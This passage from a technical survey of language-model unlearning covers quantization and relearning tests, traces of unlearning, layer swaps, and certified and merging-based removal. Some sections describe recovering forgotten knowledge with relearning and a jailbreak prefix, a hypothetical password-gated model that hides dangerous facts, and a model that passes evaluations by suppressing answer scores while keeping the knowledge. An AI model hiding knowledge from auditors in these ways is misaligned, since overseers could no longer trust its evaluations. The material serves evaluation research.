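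During unlearning, their method simulates rounding of the weights that forgetting is most sensitive to. It also trains only the layers with a high ratio of forget gradient to retain gradient, the same ratio FOM-UL uses in its score Sig. The table shows results for gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model on retain text. SURE is the remedy Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024.

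| Version | Verbatim recall | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| 4-bit with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| 4-bit with the new method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Plain 4-bit quantization almost doubled the scores for both retained and forgotten knowledge, the same pattern as in the pruning experiment. The new method kept more of the retained knowledge than SURE and about as much of the forgotten knowledge, which was still more than the full-precision model had.

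*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a verbatim recall of only 5.79 on MUSE news after 4-bit quantization, but its score for forgotten knowledge rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) confines the edit to LoRA adapters in selected parts of the model so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding.

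A hybrid needs its own compression test even if the unlearned model passed one. Swapping layers leaves fewer edited layers to suppress the forgotten material, and the rounding done in compression may weaken the edits that remain. The developer should compress the original and reference models the same way, because rounding changes their scores too.

### Relearning after the other tests have failed

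Xu and colleagues use a relearning test to divide forgetting into four regimes. Let E be accuracy and θr the weights after relearning:

Δu = E(θ0) − E(θu)

Δr = E(θ0) − E(θr)

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δu is large on the retain set as well as on the forget set. It is reversible if Δr is close to zero on the forget set. Ideally, forgetting is neither catastrophic nor reversible. After a single deletion request, Yi-6B's forgetting was usually reversible and did little harm to retained text. Repeated requests with gradient ascent caused catastrophic forgetting, and the learning rate determined whether it was reversible.

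For one of the collapsed models, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of recovering the forgotten scientific abstracts and computer code.

| Yi-6B after 100 requests | Accuracy on forgotten text (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 78.90 |
| Unlearned model | 0.00 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.00 |
| Five forget examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Paraphrased inputs | 0.03 |
| A known jailbreak prefix | 0.03 |
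| Relearning on the forget set | 78.21 |

A developer who skipped relearning would have concluded that the material was gone. The other recovery attempts may have failed because the model had collapsed. After a similar run at a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on retained text was only 6.2 percent. A model that damaged can barely answer questions, so its answers can reveal very little. A successful repair would restore its ability to answer, so failed recovery attempts on the damaged model don't show that the hybrid is safe.

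Relearning on the forget set has a drawback too, because it can teach the model the answers from scratch. Xu and colleagues therefore compared three sources of training data, in amounts up to the size of the forget set. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten text.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
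| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

Training on unrelated text restored most of the model's accuracy on the forgotten abstracts, although that text can't have taught it their content. The recovery could come from suppressed knowledge of the abstracts, but it could also come from general language skill, which is needed to predict their words and had collapsed as well. Training on almost any ordinary text might restore that skill. Measuring how much of the recovery was knowledge of the particular texts would require a retrained reference model put through the same damage and relearning.

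Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with WAGLE, which updates only the weights that most influence forgetting. Combined with gradient difference, it lowered accuracy on forgotten text from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and relearning on unrelated text raised accuracy only to 31.5 percent. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because they did not relearn on the forget set in this test. In their main experiments, a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance. The edit also lowered accuracy on retained text by 14 points.

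Fairer tests keep the answers out of the relearning data. Deeb and Roger do this by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others. KUnBR's relearning results use the same design. Benign relearning also avoids the problem by training on harmless data and checking whether forgotten material returns.

### Why similar sentences bring back forgotten facts

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that data on the forgotten subject loses most of its advantage in benign relearning when every run has the same number of training steps and is judged by its best result. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters. Researchers had assumed that relevant data works best, and the BLUR benchmark seemed to confirm this by comparing relearning data of high, medium and low relevance. But the three sets differed in size, so a model trained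 for one pass received more updates from the larger sets. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss its peak.

The paper then tested sentence form separately. It used a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned all the TOFU authors and unlearned ten of them. The target questions asked for these authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. The similarity measure was

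Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

The set about different authors brought back more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contained those names.

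To explain it, the paper compares the loss on two kinds of token in the answers:

loss ratio = L_template / L_keyword

Template tokens make up standard phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and keyword tokens make up the name. The ratio rose during unlearning, which means unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name. Training on other authors' names then restored the phrase, and the forgotten name returned with it.

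The finding suggests a risk for layer swaps, although the paper didn't test any. A swap is meant to restore ordinary phrasing, so if unlearning kept a name out mainly by damaging the phrase that leads to it, a successful repair could bring the name back without any leak from a layer that stores it. The developer can check for this by giving the unlearned model the phrase and measuring the probability of the name. If the probability is already high, unlearning was probably suppressing the name by damaging the phrase.

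The paper's remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions before unlearning. With gradient ascent, this kept the loss ratio near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer returned during relearning. Paraphrasing also reduced the damage. Word overlap with the correct answers on the retain set was 0.41, compared with 0.10 when the model unlearned the original questions. This remedy helps only if the developer can run unlearning again. For an existing model, the result is mainly useful for choosing relearning test data, which should include harmless questions that closely resemble the forget questions in form, as well as questions on the same subject.

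### Traces of the edit

An editing trace shows that a model has been unlearned, whether or not the knowledge survives. The Yi-6B model that stayed broken after relearning had lost the forgotten text, but it would be easy to recognise as damaged. An original model has all of the knowledge and no editing trace. A trace can still matter for security, because someone who knows that a model has been unlearned can concentrate on recovering what is missing.

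Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals. They used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from four models. They trained each classifier on the answers to 2,900 WMDP and 2,900 MMLU questions, then tested it on 355 new questions of each kind and on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. One type of classifier received only the written answers, which a language model first converted into vectors. The other received the hidden states after the last layer. Accuracy is in percent, and guessing would give 50.

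| Model | RMU, text, WMDP | RMU, text, MMLU | RMU, text, UltraChat | RMU, hidden states, MMLU | NPO, text, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 99.9 | 98.9 |

RMU was detectable in every model from text about the forgotten subject. On unrelated subjects, the smallest model's answers were almost indistinguishable from the original model's, while the largest model's were easy to recognise. The edit was detectable from hidden states almost every time. NPO was just as easy to detect from text alone, on any subject. RMU text classifiers trained only on WMDP answers did little better than guessing on unrelated prompts.

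Chen and colleagues also looked for traces of unlearning in the models' hidden states. They recorded these states while the models answered 3,000 MMLU questions, found the direction in which the states varied most, and compared the original and unlearned models along it. After NPO, the final hidden states of the two models were clearly separated. After RMU, the final states overlapped, but the states in the layers that RMU had edited were separated. In Zephyr-7B, the shift appeared only in the MLP output of layer 7, and in Yi-34B it appeared in layers 13, 14 and 15. A method that can find curved boundaries did separate the final hidden states after RMU, which explains why the classifier worked on them.

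A classifier trained on one model sometimes worked on others. The one trained on Zephyr-7B recognised RMU in Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B with about 99 percent accuracy, but the one trained on Llama-3.1-8B performed close to chance on all the others. For a hybrid, the classifier would also need examples from an original model fine-tuned on harmless text. Without them, it might detect any further training.

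### How a layer swap could change the trace

A swap could weaken the trace if the trace comes from damaged text. *Seamless Deception* (2026) criticises earlier detection work because it may have recognised unlearned models by their loss of fluency. Chen and colleagues' results for NPO fit this explanation, since NPO lowered Yi-34B's MMLU accuracy from 72.4 to 41.5 percent. Their results for RMU don't, because RMU lowered the same model's accuracy by less than two points and the unlearning was still detectable from the hidden states. *Seamless Deception* also found that classifiers could recognise models that concealed knowledge without losing fluency. Restoring fluent text may therefore hide the edit from someone who sees only the answers, but not from someone who can examine the hidden states.

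Restoring layers after the edited ones could also move the trace. The edited layers still shift the hidden state, but the restored layers process that shift differently from the layers they replaced. A trace that was visible in the final layer may then appear only in the middle of the model, or the reverse.

Swapping layers could add a new trace, because the hidden states at the boundary between unlearned and original layers may follow a pattern that occurs in neither the original model nor the unlearned one. The weights can also reveal the swap. Someone with a copy of the original model could compare the two models layer by layer, and the layers that differ would show where the remaining edit is, although that person would already have the forgotten knowledge.

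No published study appears to have tested any of this on a hybrid. The closest evidence comes from mixing whole models. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning to give a model a hidden signature, so that its developer can recognise stolen copies. The method makes the model forget its answers to 100 harmless questions. On each question, the signature counts as present if the model gives the old answer a probability below 0.001. A second version of the test instead requires almost no word overlap between the model's response and the old answer.

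They merged an unlearned Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned version, which had not gone through this unlearning. The first merging method, task arithmetic, adds the two models' weight changes in fixed proportions.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Signature present, task arithmetic | Signature present, TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 99% | 100% |
| 70% | 89% | 100% |
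| 80% | 11% | 100% |
| 90% | 2% | 100% |

With task arithmetic, the signature persisted until the other model supplied most of the mixture, then disappeared abruptly. This suggests that unlearning can withstand much uniform mixing, but it doesn't show what happens when whole layers return to their original weights. The TIES results are harder to interpret, because a merged model that wrote nonsense would also fail to give the old answers and so score 100 percent.

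Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned model on ordinary conversations. By the probability test, the signature remained on 87 percent of the questions after 1,000 steps, 61 percent after 5,000 and 23 percent after 20,000. In this case, it faded because the old answers became likely again, so a developer should not take a vanished signature as evidence of better forgetting.

### Locating what survives by splicing layers

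Surviving knowledge leaves another kind of trace. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied such traces in speech recognition models that simulate children adopted from abroad. They trained the models on one language, then switched abruptly to another. The switch caused ordinary forgetting, not deliberate unlearning, but this is the closest experiment to a layer swap that tests for remaining knowledge.

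After a model trained on German was switched to French, its accuracy in predicting the next piece of a German word soon fell to 25.9 percent, about the same as when the researchers gave it shuffled audio. Yet a linear probe could still identify German speech sounds better from its early layers than from those of a model trained only on French. The switched model's early layers also still grouped German recordings slightly more like a German model's did.

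The researchers then trained the model on German again and counted the steps it took to reach 70 percent accuracy. It needed 14.3 percent fewer steps than a model that had learned only French. Learning any earlier language might have helped, so they added a control model that had switched from English to French. The model with early German still needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than this control, so most of the advantage came from German.

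To find out which layers were responsible, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the model that had forgotten German and the one that had never seen it. After each swap, they froze nearly all the weights and trained the first and last parts of the swapped layers on French for 2,000 steps so that the layers could work together. Then they measured how quickly the models learned German. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the difference between the two models most, which indicates that much of the surviving advantage was in those layers.

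The same design would suit an unlearned language model. A developer would replace one group of its layers with layers from the retrained reference, fine-tune the result on forgotten facts, and count the steps it takes to reach a fixed accuracy. If replacing a group makes the model relearn no faster than the reference, that group probably holds much of the surviving knowledge. A control model that has unlearned different facts would show whether the faster relearning is specific to the forgotten facts. Any adaptation between the replacement and the test should use only harmless text, but even harmless sentences can bring the answers back if they have the wrong form.

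## What layer replacement can and cannot guarantee

A developer could make three promises about a hybrid that has passed its tests: that the model reveals no forgotten material on the prompts tested, that nobody can recover the material within a stated effort, and, most strictly, that the weights are as if training had never used the forget set. The argument here rests on definitions and on results for other methods.

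### Three promises

A guarantee of no leaks on tested prompts covers only the model's output, so a model that has learned to refuse can meet it with all its knowledge intact.

"Resistance to recovery" concerns the information still in the weights, and the term means little unless the developer states how much recovery effort the model should resist. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay about Deeb and Roger's relearning experiments, argues for this stricter aim because a new jailbreak can extract whatever information the weights still contain. None of the methods in those 2024 experiments came close to this aim, though KUnBR has since done better.

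A guarantee based on a single fine-tuning recipe covers only that recipe. According to a discussion below the essay, one method meant to withstand fine-tuning failed when the attacker chose a better learning rate, and another failed against LoRA. The discussion also describes a hypothetical model that resists fine-tuning and outputs dangerous facts only after a password, so it would pass the relearning test even though it still contained all of those facts.

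"Equivalence to retraining" compares the whole procedure with training that never used the forget set. Let A be the training procedure, D all the training data, F the forget set and R the rest of D. Training is partly random, so A(R) is a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if its results have the same distribution as A(R). Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, use a common relaxation called (ε, δ)-unlearning. For every set O of possible models, it requires

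Pr[unlearned model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model in O] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The reference may also go through the unlearning procedure, as long as it never uses F. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an address that 1 percent of reference models would reveal could come from at most 1.1 percent of unlearned models. With ε = 50, the permitted factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which rules out almost nothing.

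Such a certificate guarantees similarity to the reference but not usefulness. Dolgova and Stich show that an image classifier's accuracy fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent when an earlier certified method added noise to all its weights.

Many researchers use "approximate" more loosely. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes approximate unlearning as reducing the data's influence without guaranteeing complete removal. The usual methods for language models are approximate in this sense and have no proven ε.

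Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measured how much this difference matters. Their auditor randomly includes half of the candidate batches in training, unlearns them, and then guesses from the resulting model which batches it had included. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor would be right half the time. Accuracy above that level gives a lower bound on ε. On image data and Shakespeare's text, the bounds were very small for methods with proofs but often exceeded 50 to 60 for methods without them, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set. A large bound is strong evidence against equivalence, but a small one doesn't prove good unlearning, because a better auditor might guess more accurately.

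### Why original layers cannot provide equivalence

A swap from the original model cannot establish equivalence to retraining, for reasons that follow from the definition:

1. The original model learned from all of D, including F. Training on F influenced the layers it updated.
2. The swap copies some of those layers unchanged, so their weights still carry that influence.
3. Equivalence applies to the complete set of weights. If nobody can distinguish the hybrid from the reference, nobody can distinguish any one of its layers from the reference's layer either.
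4. The restored layer would therefore have to meet the standard before any unlearning took place, and copying it does nothing to bring that about.

Suppose training with fixed random seeds gives a weight the value 0.80 with F and 0.78 without it. A hybrid that restores this weight always has 0.80, and the reference never does. No finite ε can account for this, so δ would have to be 1, which makes the guarantee meaningless. Restoring only half the difference, with m = 0.5, doesn't avoid the problem, because the result still depends on the original weight. Randomness in training can make the two models harder to tell apart, and F may have barely affected some layers, but the developer would need a proof or retrained references to show that. The problem clearly doesn't arise for a layer that stayed frozen throughout training on F and every later stage.

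Suppression by the remaining unlearned layers doesn't change how the restored layers came about.

A swap can also invalidate a certificate the unlearned model already had. Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which damages accuracy less than adding noise to all of them at once. Their proof requires the procedure to treat every block, so putting one original block back would leave part of the model outside the proof. Later training on retained data is safer. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as post-processing, a step that never accesses the forgotten data and so can't weaken the guarantee. A layer swap accesses that data indirectly through the original weights, and PTP-U's recovery stage does so through the original model's predictions.

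A restored layer doesn't count as unlearned just because it could have arisen from other data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show that different batches of examples can produce nearly the same training step, so someone can replace the batches that contain a forgotten example and arrive at almost identical weights. If a possible origin in other data were enough, an untouched original model could count as unlearned. Thudi and colleagues conclude that weights alone can't prove unlearning, and that an auditor can check only which procedure the developer ran. In a swap, that procedure includes copying layers trained on the forget set.

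The layers left in place are unlikely to match the reference either. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term. They prove that, for linear models, gradient ascent can increase the difference between two models that learned the same data in different orders. If each step multiplies their difference by 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps, so the two models can't both be close to the same reference.

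Language models showed a similar effect. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, placing the one to be forgotten first, second, third or last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the forgotten responses by 14.9 when their dataset came first, 7.2 when it came second, 8.2 when it came third and 2.9 when it came last. The argument assumes a single reference model for all four orders. A reference model trained in the same order as the original would be a fairer target, but gradients from the forget set alone don't reveal that order. The result also doesn't cover unlearning methods that use retained data.

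### Clean donors and exact unlearning by merging

Layer replacement can guarantee removal if the donor never saw the forget set and every layer trained on that set is replaced. Suppose a developer fine-tuned only layers 20 to 23 on customer records that the base model never saw. Restoring the base model's versions of those layers removes every trace of the records from the weights, but it also removes everything else the layers learned during fine-tuning.

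If the developer had trained the other layers too, those layers would also carry the influence of the records. Using layers from a clean donor removes that influence only from the layers replaced, so equivalence requires replacing every layer that the forget set affected. Even the choice of layers can matter under the strict definition, because a developer who picks a range by measuring leakage on forget prompts has used the forget set to build the final model.

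In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by keeping data sources separate from the start. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each source, such as one person's posts, and record the change in weights, called a task vector. The merged model is the base plus the average of these vectors. To delete a source, they remove its vector from the average.

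Suppose three sources change one weight by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.04, for an average of 0.02. Removing the third source gives (3 × 0.02 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.01, exactly the average of the other two. The subtraction works because the third source never influenced the other vectors. In ordinary training, each update starts from weights that earlier data has already changed, so no layer or vector contains one source's contribution alone.

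The method needs several conditions:

- The base model must never have seen the data. The method can't remove something that the base model learned in pretraining.
- Each source must have its own fine-tuning run, without information from the others. TIES breaks this condition because it chooses the direction of each weight change by comparing all the models.
- The data must still be available, because Kuo and colleagues save storage by discarding the individual vectors and recomputing one when a deletion request arrives.
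- The recomputed vector must match the old one, which requires the same random seeds, software and hardware.

Simple averaging also reduces accuracy. After merging models for 200 TOFU authors, the probability of the correct answers fell to about the level of the base model without fine-tuning. To address this, Kuo and colleagues introduce SIFT-Masks, which randomly assigns each weight a direction, up or down, before training and allows every source to move the weight only in that direction. It then stores a mask showing which weights each source changed. When answering a question about one author, the model applies that author's mask to the merged changes. This kept the probability of correct TOFU answers above 0.9. The masks for 500 sources take about as much storage as 16 full models, and the system has to identify which mask to apply to each question.

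Removing 500 sources one at a time took about 250 times less computation than retraining on the remaining sources after each deletion request. The experiments used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Even exact unlearning doesn't remove every privacy risk. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) extracted forgotten data by using the model from before unlearning to guide the exactly unlearned one. A developer who keeps the original model as a donor therefore also has to keep it secure.

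### Subtracting an estimate of the data's influence

Most developers did not train each source separately, but many have saved earlier checkpoints. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, use such a checkpoint in a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA). They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, with weights θc, and fine-tune it on the forget set to obtain θcF. The difference estimates what the forget set did to the weights:

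v_F = θcF − θc

θu = θ0 − α v_F + β v_R

The vector v_R comes from a similar run on retained examples, and α and β set the size of each correction. The retain term is optional. The computation grows with the size of the forget set, so MSA needs much less computation than retraining.

MSA remains approximate because fine-tuning the checkpoint on the forget set isn't the same as the original training. In a simplified example, each document moves a weight halfway towards its own target. The weight starts at 0, the forgotten document has a target of 8, and the retained document has a target of 4. Training on the retained document alone gives 2, which is the ideal result. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the forgotten document gives v_F = 4.

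| Actual training order | Original weight | After subtracting v_F | α that would give 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, then retained | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Retained, then forgotten | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The right α depends on the order of training, and finding it exactly requires the model that unlearning is meant to avoid training. A real model has billions of weights, so a single α is unlikely to suit them all.

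The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after forgetting 10 percent of the TOFU authors. GPT-4o compared each answer with the true answer, the retrained reference's answer and several false ones. "Forgets" is the share of forget questions on which the answer was not closest to the truth. "Matches reference" is the share of forget questions on which the answer was closest to the reference's. "Retains" is the share of other questions on which the answer matched the truth or the reference.

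| Model | Forgets | Matches reference | Retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MSA | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Vector computed from the original model | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

MSA matched the reference most often, and the last row suggests that a clean checkpoint is important. The vector damaged retained knowledge far more when Rezaei and colleagues computed it from the original model, which already knew the forgotten authors. The reference's score of 0.98 is too high a target because the test compares that model with its own answers. A model retrained with a different seed might invent different facts about the same authors and score well below 0.98.

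MSA also works less well with an older checkpoint. With the last checkpoint before OLMo-2-7B learned about the authors, at about 4 trillion tokens, MSA scored 0.42 for matching the reference and 0.82 for retention. With a checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, it scored 0.31 and 0.64.

Using the old checkpoint would discard everything the model learned afterwards. The Rewind-to-Delete method instead returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains again on the retained data. It has a formal guarantee, but it needs more compute as the amount of retained data grows, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that its proof covers only training that uses the full dataset at every step.

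### How close methods come to a matched reference

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, designed an experiment to measure directly how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one. They continued pretraining small models on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to retain. They then trained a reference model on the same stream without the facts to be forgotten. They repeated this with nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and five random seeds, for a total of 45 cases.

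Returning fully to the base model removes the four retained facts as well as the forgotten ones, so it does not work as a simple solution. After a full rollback, the loss on the retained facts was 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the reference. Replacing every affected layer with a clean base version would have the same drawback.

Yang and Yeung compare two suppression methods, gradient ascent and NPO, with what they call restoration methods. One restoration method trains the model to match the base model on forgotten facts and the original model on retained ones. Another subtracts a task vector. They measure distance from the reference by KL divergence, which is how much two models' predictions differ. When the methods had forgotten about equally well, the distance was about 2 to 4 for restoration methods and about 5 to 7 for suppression methods. On TOFU, it was about 0.1 for restoration and about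 0.7 to 1.2 for suppression.

This result doesn't support layer swaps, even though the methods have similar names. The restoration methods return predictions about forgotten facts to what they were before the model learned those facts, whereas a layer swap restores weights from after the model learned them.

Yang and Yeung themselves found that the distance is also a poor measure of forgetting. It uses only wordings that appeared in training or unlearning. On new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, models that scored adequately on it had a loss 2.82 lower than a model that had never learned those facts, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Matching the base model's predictions looked good by this distance but failed a stricter evaluation in every case.

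Most developers have no retrained reference, so Yang and Yeung also tried to certify models without one. Fixed limits on damage didn't work, since even the retrained reference met all of them in only 1 of 45 cases, partly because it had never learned the retained facts perfectly. Two references trained on the same data could also differ by about 0.93 in their loss on a fact, so no method should have to match a reference more closely than that.

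A better test compares the forgotten facts with similar invented facts that no model had learned. For both groups, it measures how much the model's loss on new paraphrases differs from the base model's. If this value is clearly lower for the forgotten facts, the model still knows something about them. The test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But only 28 percent of the unlearned models that passed were equivalent, within the noise of retraining, to a model that had never learned the facts.

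The test also fails when a model can infer forgotten facts from retained data. A retrained TOFU reference had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, because it had learned their style from other authors. Its loss on new questions of a different kind was about 8. No unlearned model could reach that level, so the test rejected all of them. Without the retrained reference, a developer can't tell how much a model should know about such facts.

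The result most relevant to layer replacement is Yang and Yeung's attack on unlearning evaluation. They left a model's knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, this model passed every test based only on its predictions, including tests calibrated with the reference. A hybrid may do equally well on these tests if its remaining unlearned layers lower the scores of such answers without removing the knowledge. Relearning tests or access to the weights could reveal that the knowledge remains.

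### What zero leaks in 300 prompts means

Suppose a hybrid gives no forgotten answer to 300 independent prompts. If its true leak rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below about 1 percent. A rate just below this limit would still mean nearly 10,000 leaks in a million such prompts. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 prompts without a leak.

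The calculation applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. A limit calculated from ordinary English questions does not apply to questions in German, long conversations or prompts that an attacker has optimised.

Related prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If the 300 prompts are ten paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and all ten paraphrases of a question leak or stay safe together, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit rises to about 9.5 percent. Yang and Yeung make the same adjustment to one of their own results, for a procedure that selects unlearned models. The procedure made no mistakes of one kind in 45 cases, which gives a limit of 6.4 percent. Treating the nine models as the independent units raises the limit to 28.3 percent.

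Choosing a hybrid by its test results weakens the claim further. A hybrid that leaks on 1 percent of prompts has a 4.9 percent chance of showing no leaks in a 300-prompt test. If a developer tested all 528 contiguous ranges of a 32-layer model and every hybrid had that leak rate, about 26 would show no leaks. The final test therefore needs prompts that the developer did not use to select the layers.

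### What a developer can claim

An honest statement should describe the procedure, since that is what an auditor can check against training logs and saved checkpoints. It should also give the limits of each test. The following example uses invented figures for a model with 2,000 facts to forget and an available retrained reference:

We used NPO to unlearn the forget set, then restored layers 0 to 7 from the model as it was before unlearning, which had learned from the forget set. After choosing the layers, we tested the final model on 300 new prompts, each about a different fact, drawn at random from our collection of ordinary English questions about the forgotten facts. We found no leaks. Assuming that the results are independent, we have 95 percent confidence that the leak rate on questions drawn this way, with the same sampling settings, is below 1 percent. We also fine-tuned the model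 on 1,600 of the forgotten facts for up to 500 steps, using three learning rates, both with and without LoRA, and tested it on the other 400. Its accuracy on those 400 was never more than 3 percentage points above that of a retrained reference after the same fine-tuning. Other prompts, compression or more extensive training may still recover forgotten material. We do not claim that this model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set, or that its weights contain no information from that set.
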